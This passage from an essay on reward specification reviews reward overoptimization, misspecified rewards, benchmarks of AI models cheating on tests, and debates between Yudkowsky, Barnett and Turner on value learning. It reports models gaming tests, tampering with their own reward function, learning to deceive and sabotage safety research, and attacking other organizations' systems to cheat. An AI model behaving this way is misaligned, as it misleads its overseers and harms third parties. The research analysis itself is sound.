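Stronger optimization needs a more exact reward in both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), so for a given *α*, a developer needs a proxy with half the *β* to optimize twice as far before the true score starts to fall. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* when *β* = *α*/(1 + log *d*), so *β* also has to shrink as *d* grows, but more slowly than for best-of-*n*.

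This extra exactness doesn't always take extra human work. Gao and colleagues found that *β* fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, even though every proxy learned from the same number of choices. Developers can therefore get some of the exactness from more computing, but not all of it, because proxies of every size did little better than chance when they learned from fewer than about 2,000 choices.

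### Which errors do the damage

Random errors in a reward are fairly harmless. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and that both follow normal distributions. For each point that the proxy score rises, the true score rises on average by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. Noise like this wastes some of the optimizer's effort but never makes the true score fall.

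Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and an optimizer can then produce answers far longer than anyone would want. A reward for a strong optimizer therefore has to score unusual behaviour correctly, which designers are least likely to have thought of.

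A more capable language model didn't need a more exact reward in this experiment. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. The larger policy started with better answers but didn't exploit the proxy more. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

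### A simpler algorithm with the same reward

Comparing the two optimizers is also a rare test of the conservation hypothesis, because best-of-*n* sampling is much simpler than PPO. It generates several answers and keeps the best one, without training the policy.

Best-of-*n* sampling moved the policy a much shorter distance than PPO for the same gain, so it isn't fair to compare them at equal *d*. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were fairly similar, though PPO was behind at first and then reached a higher peak. A developer who switched from PPO to best-of-*n*, the simpler algorithm, would need a better reward to reach the same peak, as the hypothesis predicts. But this is only one comparison, and it doesn't measure how much work the better reward would take.

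The problem also persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgements used as the true score. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Doubling the optimization can mean squaring the data

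Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, for a simplified model, that the average gain in true score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is the spread of the true scores, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising, and further optimization risks making the answers worse.

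If *p* = 1, the logarithm for 10,000 comparisons is about 9.9, which is the largest useful *K*. Doubling *K* would take about 200 million comparisons and raise the maximum gain by only 41%. At two minutes per comparison, the human work would grow from about 333 hours to nearly 7 million hours.

The simplified model is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that one answer's score contains no information about any other's. But the rule also fitted experiments with real reward models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score grew roughly as the square root of log *M*, which accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply under both. The experiments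 used no human judges and only approximated reinforcement learning, but they are still good evidence that the human work can grow much faster than the optimization it supports.

### More capable agents, worse results

Hand-written rewards can have the same problem. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They kept each reward fixed and mainly varied the size of the agent's network. For five of the nine, larger networks scored lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

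In one simulation, cars merged onto a highway. The true goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and an eleventh is on the ramp. If it merges, the others have to slow down, and all eleven average 27 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other ten can drive at 30, and the average is 300/11 ≈ 27.3. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which scored better but left its passenger stuck.

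Larger networks lowered the true reward in one of the four cases where the reward measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing, left something out or covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that designers should worry more about what they measure than about exact weights.

Greater ability can also be harmless. In the video game, the agent flew a plane and was rewarded for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score.

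Sometimes the weaker learner even needs the more exact reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an agent in a grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had artificial "needs" that grew over time, and relieving them earned a small reward. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs directly. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total, while in every layout that Metoyer checked, some successful route with the reset action earned at least 1.46. The best policy would therefore use the reset once or twice and still finish the task, but PPO didn't find it. PPO learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action but in only 2 of 80 with it. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, PPO succeeded in every run. A better learner could have finished the task without that change to the reward.

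### Do newer language models cheat more?

Since 2025, evaluators have measured how often language models get a high score by cheating. They mostly test finished models, so the results depend on what the model learned in training as well as how flawed the test is.

The worst results come from some very capable models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimated length of tasks Sol could do ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

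*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two comparisons across many models in which more capable models generally cheated more, though with different exceptions. The exceptions were OpenAI's models in a study by the company Cursor and Anthropic's Claude models in a test called ImpossibleBench.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It gave agents 30 programming tasks with two sets of tests. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones checked whether the features worked together. All the leading agents did very well on the visible tests, but smaller models did worse on the hidden ones. Some of this gap may be due to weaker programming, since a model can fail a hidden test without trying to cheat.

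Other researchers have looked for more direct ways to count cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judged clear cases very well and that hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

Some of the newest models do well in the most recent figures. The safety company Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November 2026.

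These differences are too large to explain by ability alone, so how developers train their models probably matters a great deal. A strong model can work with a less exact test if it has already learned in training to do what people intend. Some of the effort of specifying the reward may have moved into that training, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Instructions against cheating also seem to work better than they used to. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a model cheated in 80% of attempts at one task. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking for methods that the designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an instruction against cheating reduced the model's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% on programming problems that were impossible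 to solve honestly. The same short addition to the specification had a smaller effect on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, reducing its rate from 45.0% to 37.5%.

Exact tests are still needed when reward hacking is rare. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but Rogero notes that models that behave well on the benchmark's standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Rare failures can also be more serious in stronger models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked other organizations' computer systems, apparently to cheat on tests.

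### Treating the reward as evidence

Instead of making the reward more exact, designers can build a system that doesn't take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that the designer tested it in some training environment, where it worked well. If *r\** is the true reward and *r̃* the written one, then

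$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\lambda\, E[\text{true reward in training when the robot pursues } \tilde{r}]\right)$$

where a larger *λ* means that the designer is better at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to work backwards from the written reward to the probable true ones.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets about lava. The robot initially treats two possibilities as equally likely: stepping in lava loses no points, or it loses 10. Training included no lava, so both possibilities predict the same behaviour there, and the written reward is no evidence for either. If the robot later meets lava, it expects to lose 5 points by crossing, so a detour that loses 3 is worthwhile. A robot that plans for the worst case would accept a detour that loses up to 10.

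In small grid worlds, this approach did much better than following the written reward literally, and the robot avoided lava even when its designer had given it no way to label lava. The designer can therefore leave situations that never came up in training out of the reward. But the robot may also avoid a harmless puddle because it is unfamiliar. The method doesn't help with a flaw the designer overlooked in training, because it assumes the robot behaved there roughly as the designer wanted.

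### Stopping early and asking again

Developers can also limit the optimization. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, stopping best-of-*n* sampling at *d* = 5 keeps the full gain of 2.5. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early. It didn't give a better true score at any given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A limit prevents harm but gives up any further improvement. To know where to set it, developers need either fresh human judgements or a rule such as the one Aouad and colleagues propose.

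To go further, developers can collect new judgements of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If they split the optimization into *k* equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of *βd* log *k*. For example, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5 in reinforcement learning, the true score falls back to zero at *d* ≈ 7.4 with one round, but would be about 5.1 at the same *d* with four. The prediction relies on simplifying assumptions, and people have to do more specification work in each round.

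Ensembles need no new judgements. Developers train several reward models and distrust answers whose scores vary widely, for instance by using only the lowest score. If three models give an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and a strange one 1, 4 and 5, the ordinary answer wins by 1.9 to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical way to reduce over-optimization. They don't eliminate it, according to a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that Aouad and colleagues cite. One reason is that models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, such as overrating longer answers, and then their scores won't vary enough to expose it.

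Developers can also try to limit the consequences of reward exploitation without preventing it. Anthropic found that when models learned to cheat in training, they also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. With "inoculation prompting", developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed, so that cheating doesn't teach it to disobey. Rogero describes this as more successful than training with human feedback, which stopped the bad behaviour in casual conversations but not in complex tasks. But inoculation has known gaps, and researchers don't fully understand why it works. It also doesn't teach the model to do the intended task, so developers still have to repair the reward to get the task done.

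## Must human values be specified in full?

People probably don't need to write out all their values, because language models can already supply most of the judgements such a list would contain. It is much less clear how to make a system act on those judgements when it is far more capable than people.

### A machine that grants wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines an optimizer much stronger than any real one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Your elderly mother is in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until the outcome you chose occurs. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but its scanner can match your mother to a photograph, so you tell it that an outcome is better the further she gets from the centre of the building.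 The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

The pump gives each outcome a probability of being reset. If outcome *o* ordinarily has probability *p(o)*, and the pump resets it with probability *r(o)*, then the probability that it finally happens is

$$P(o) = \frac{p(o)\,(1 - r(o))}{\sum_{o'} p(o')\,(1 - r(o'))}$$

Stronger optimization can make the same wish more likely to end in an explosion than a rescue. Suppose that firefighters would leave your mother 30 metres from the centre and an explosion would throw her 100 metres, and that the explosion is ordinarily a million times less likely. If the chance of escaping a reset doubles with every 10 metres, the explosion's odds relative to a rescue rise by a factor of 2⁷ = 128, and a rescue is still about 7,800 times as likely. If the chance grows tenfold with every 10 metres, those odds rise by a factor of ten million, and the explosion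 becomes ten times as likely as a rescue.

You could forbid explosions, but then your mother might fall out of a window and break her neck. The pump even has a regret button, and it strongly avoids any future in which you press it. In the story, a burning beam kills you before you can reach the button. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The argument runs roughly like this:

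1. The optimizer takes nothing into account except what the wish states.
2. It can reach far more outcomes than the wisher can foresee and forbid one by one.
3. People care about many things that don't reduce to a single one, such as happiness, and any of them might matter to the choice.
4. If the wish leaves something out, an outcome that sacrifices it may score higher than every outcome the wisher would like.
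5. So a wish is safe only if it includes everything the wisher cares about.

In Premise 1, the argument assumes that the optimizer has no relevant prior knowledge. This is true of the pump, which has no information about people. But the premise would also hold for a system that had exact knowledge of what people wanted and didn't act on it. Much of the later dispute is about whether it matters if a system lacks this knowledge or has it and doesn't act on it.

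Yudkowsky allows for one kind of safe genie, which shares all the wisher's values. You could tell it "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", and this short wish would be enough because the genie would contain everything else. The argument therefore supports a minimum amount of task knowledge for the system as a whole, which the objective has to supply in full only when no other part of the system contains any. It doesn't support strict conservation, because the length of the wish depends on human values and not on how simple the pump is. A pump with twice as many parts would need the same wish unless the new parts contained some knowledge of people.

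Premise 4 is only that an omission may be disastrous. Yudkowsky went further in later essays, arguing that a future designed without regard for boredom might consist of one excellent experience, replayed forever. Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, objects that such examples are very specific ways for values to be slightly different. Omitting a value is also a bigger mistake than weighting it slightly wrong, as Pan and colleagues' experiments with flawed rewards suggest.

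### A judge that anyone can call

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that language models have made the wish much easier to state. GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and followed instructions as people meant them. Barnett thinks this put it on the way to solving the problem of specifying values, by which he means having "an actual function that can tell you the value of any outcome". Developers could describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether the outcome was good, and use the answer as a score.

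A function that anyone can call to get an answer about human values provides more than an AI system that merely understands them, because such a system might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Description length makes the saving easy to see. Write *V* for a function that gives people's judgements of outcomes, and *W* for a pretrained model. Then

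$$K(V) \le K(W) + K(V \mid W) + c$$

where *K(V | W)* is the length of the shortest program that produces *V* for someone who already has *W*. The question "Would people be glad if this happened?" has 38 characters, or about 300 bits. If a model's answers to it were good enough, *K(V | W)* would be little more than that, however large *K(V)* is. On this view the effort has moved into pretrained knowledge. The hours have mostly gone, since people wrote the training text for other reasons.

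Barnett's critics at MIRI had recognized that a machine might learn human values instead of being given a full description of them. He quotes a page from Arbital, a website that published explanations of AI alignment, which says that a function that learns human values from evidence is plausibly much shorter than a direct description of them, but that as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal version that survived criticism. Nate Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, also warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed and that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor".

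Timing was part of the difficulty, because a judge is more useful if it exists while AI systems are still fairly weak than if it arrives with a superintelligence. Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected AI to master language only shortly before it reached human-level general intelligence, too late for people to use that ability in designing it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't predict such good language models so early.

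The weak point in Barnett's argument is the step from a model answering questions well to the model being safe to optimize. He describes the problem as finding a function that a system can safely maximize, but his evidence is that GPT-4's judgments approach those of an average person. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models also agreed with the true score on ordinary answers, yet strong optimization still found answers that they scored far too highly. A language model that gives good advice on everyday choices might therefore still be dangerous to use as the function a system maximizes.

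### Knowing what is good and wanting it

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Yudkowsky replied that "shaping preference" is hard even in theory, while teaching an AI system to predict accurately is straightforward in theory. He says he has not thought at any time since 1996 that predicting what people approve of would be hard for a superintelligence. In his view, complexity matters because nobody knows how to give an AI system a chosen goal, and a system is very unlikely to acquire a complicated goal by luck. In May 2024, he added a note to the 2007 essay saying that the essay is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want.

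The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests.

| Claim | Barnett | Yudkowsky and his allies |
|---|---|---|
| AI can learn to predict human judgements | Agrees | Agree |
| People can now get a usable function that scores outcomes | Largely agrees | Say this was never the main difficulty |
| Such a function makes it much easier to give an AI good goals | Agrees | Disagree |
| GPT-4 cares about human values | Doesn't claim this | See no reason to believe it |

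Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a function that scores outcomes makes it easier to give an AI good goals. Barnett argues that it does, because an AI would only have to care about the output of a particular function, and pointing to a function is simple. Yudkowsky replies that any such function has to run on something physical. If the function is a person pressing a button, an AI that learns to value button presses might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

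One of Barnett's critics remarked that a program could phone a stranger and ask what is good. That program would also be very short, but it wouldn't align a superintelligence. Another participant answered that a stranger would lack context and be far too slow, while a language model could be part of the system and use the same information as the rest of it. This answers the practical objection well, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the system would be guided by the language model's judgment.

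Yudkowsky's allies also argue that knowledge should be easier to instil than goals. False beliefs cause mistakes on many kinds of task, so training tends to correct those beliefs, but a system can be excellent at astrophysics whatever its goals are. Critics reply that developers control the training score and can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise wrong answers. That works for behaviour the developers can see and judge, but a system with an unintended goal might behave well throughout training so that it can pursue that goal later.

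Description length helps to locate the remaining problem. Suppose that training favours goals with short descriptions, so that, among goals that fit the training data equally well, goal *G* has a probability proportional to 2 to the power −*K(G | W)*. If the intended goal takes 300 bits and an unintended one takes 280, the odds against the intended goal are

$$2^{300 - 280} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

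As one participant pointed out, better world knowledge shortens the descriptions of all goals, so it doesn't necessarily improve these odds. Nobody has shown that networks acquire goals this way, but the calculation explains how human values could become easy to state but remain unlikely to be learned.

A single training example could rule out the unintended goal if the two goals led to different behaviour on it. The dangerous goals are those for which training includes no such example, much as Mindermann and Armstrong's reversed planner and reward can't be told apart from the originals by behaviour. If Yudkowsky's side is right, developers who have a short description of human values still have to make a system pursue it. That problem is separate from specification and could take any amount of work to solve.

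Current models provide evidence for both sides. A year after his essay, Barnett restated his claim in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually do what users mean and don't carry a literal reading to extremes. That is true of most everyday requests. Yet the model that METR asked not to cheat in 2025 cheated just as often, though it could surely understand the request. Some newer models cheat much less, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training, at least at current levels of ability.

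### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, questions whether training produces a system that tries to maximise its reward at all. In a basic policy gradient method, when a policy with parameters *θ* takes action *a* in state *s* and receives reward *R*, the parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

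The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and *η* sets the step size. The reward only scales the change. Nothing in the formula makes the policy represent *R* or adopt it as a goal.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, and these are probably about rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button exists. If it cares about tidying, it would have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about the button and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

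One strategy for alignment is to capture what people want in a loss function so exactly that an AI could safely care about nothing else. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls this degree of exactness "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Someone who wants a dog to learn to stand on its hind legs may reward it for lifting its front paws, even though they don't value raised paws. Byrnes similarly looks for a reward that would make an AI care about people, whether or not anyone can write down what those people value.

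If Turner is right that a reward isn't a wish, Yudkowsky's conclusion about wishes doesn't apply to rewards. A designer would have to work out what each reward will teach, which could be easier or harder than describing human values. In a 2026 talk about human motivation, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension between the demand that reward be simple enough to match innate signals and the demand that it be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. On Turner's view, a reward only has to meet the first demand.

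The strongest reply is that many systems do optimize their objective directly. Best-of-*n* sampling picks the answer that scores highest, and AlphaEvolve keeps the programs its evaluator scores highly, so a flaw in the scoring affects the result regardless of any network's goals. Turner later clarified that the essay is about policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions that the writer Gwern has disputed this topic with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

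Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry about the trained agent itself. A simple agent may just associate reward with doing what people ask, like a bear that does tricks for fish. A smarter one could realise it would get far more reward by overwriting the place in memory where the reward is stored. Even the possibility of doing this later would give it reasons to protect itself and deceive people. The reasoning is sound for an agent that wants reward above all, but Turner disputes that training produces such agents.

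The evidence so far mostly favours Turner on that point. In a follow-up about the models of 2025, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes this tampering from "specification gaming", which is common and includes writing the expected test results into a program. But people can rarely tell why a model acted as it did, and a model that mentions "reward" in its reasoning may use the word only to mean doing well.

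Turner has also withdrawn part of the original argument. In 2022 he assumed that a system would have learned nothing about reward early in training and so couldn't learn to seek it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, and they may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs pursue it. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if a system that nobody had trained or told to seek reward tampered with its reward signal and chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.

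Specification gaming can occur even in a system that does not seek reward. If a reward gives points for faked test results, training can teach the system to fake them. Turner's objection therefore weakens the case for an objective that would be safe under unlimited optimization, but designers still need one that correctly scores the behaviour a system tries in training.

### Aiming for less than everything

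Yudkowsky doesn't think that a first superintelligence would need a full set of human values. In a later essay that Barnett quotes, he says that by alignment he doesn't mean matching exact human values, and that current techniques can't even produce an AI that doesn't kill nearly everyone. In the 2023 discussion, he suggests aiming for properties such as corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and low impact on the world. He argues that a model can't learn these as values from human text, because humans don't have them. A reader objected that people write about both ideas, so a model can at least learn what they mean.

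Giving an AI a narrower goal could greatly reduce the minimum that its designers must specify. Another participant would be satisfied with an AI that accepted correction, built the technology to scan and simulate human brains, and then shut itself down. Its designers would not have to specify how many people should exist or what makes their lives go well, but they would still need some way to make it stop.

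Opinions differ on how far an AI's motives could depart from human ones before the risk became too great. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that AIs with alien motives might be reliable enough for real use, even in situations unlike their training. The paper is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

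*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives some support to Barnett's view that knowledge of values can come without unwanted goals. It argues that training a network purely to predict should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this has held up as models have grown. It puts the risk from such training at 1–5%, down from an earlier estimate of 5–10%. Risks remain from later training, which turns the predictor into an agent.

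In November 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, responded to a new book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its charge of unfalsifiability has some force. If we would expect good behaviour today from both a trustworthy system and a deceptive one, then that behaviour can't refute either the pessimists or the optimists. A prediction as specific as Turner's is more useful than further argument about the burden of proof.

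An obedient AI that didn't take instructions too literally could still be hard to instruct. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that people could never have imagined and that human concepts fit badly. A language model trained on human text could produce a verdict on such an option, but people would have no settled judgement for it to match. They would have to work out what they thought as the options appeared, so nobody could do that part of the specification in advance.
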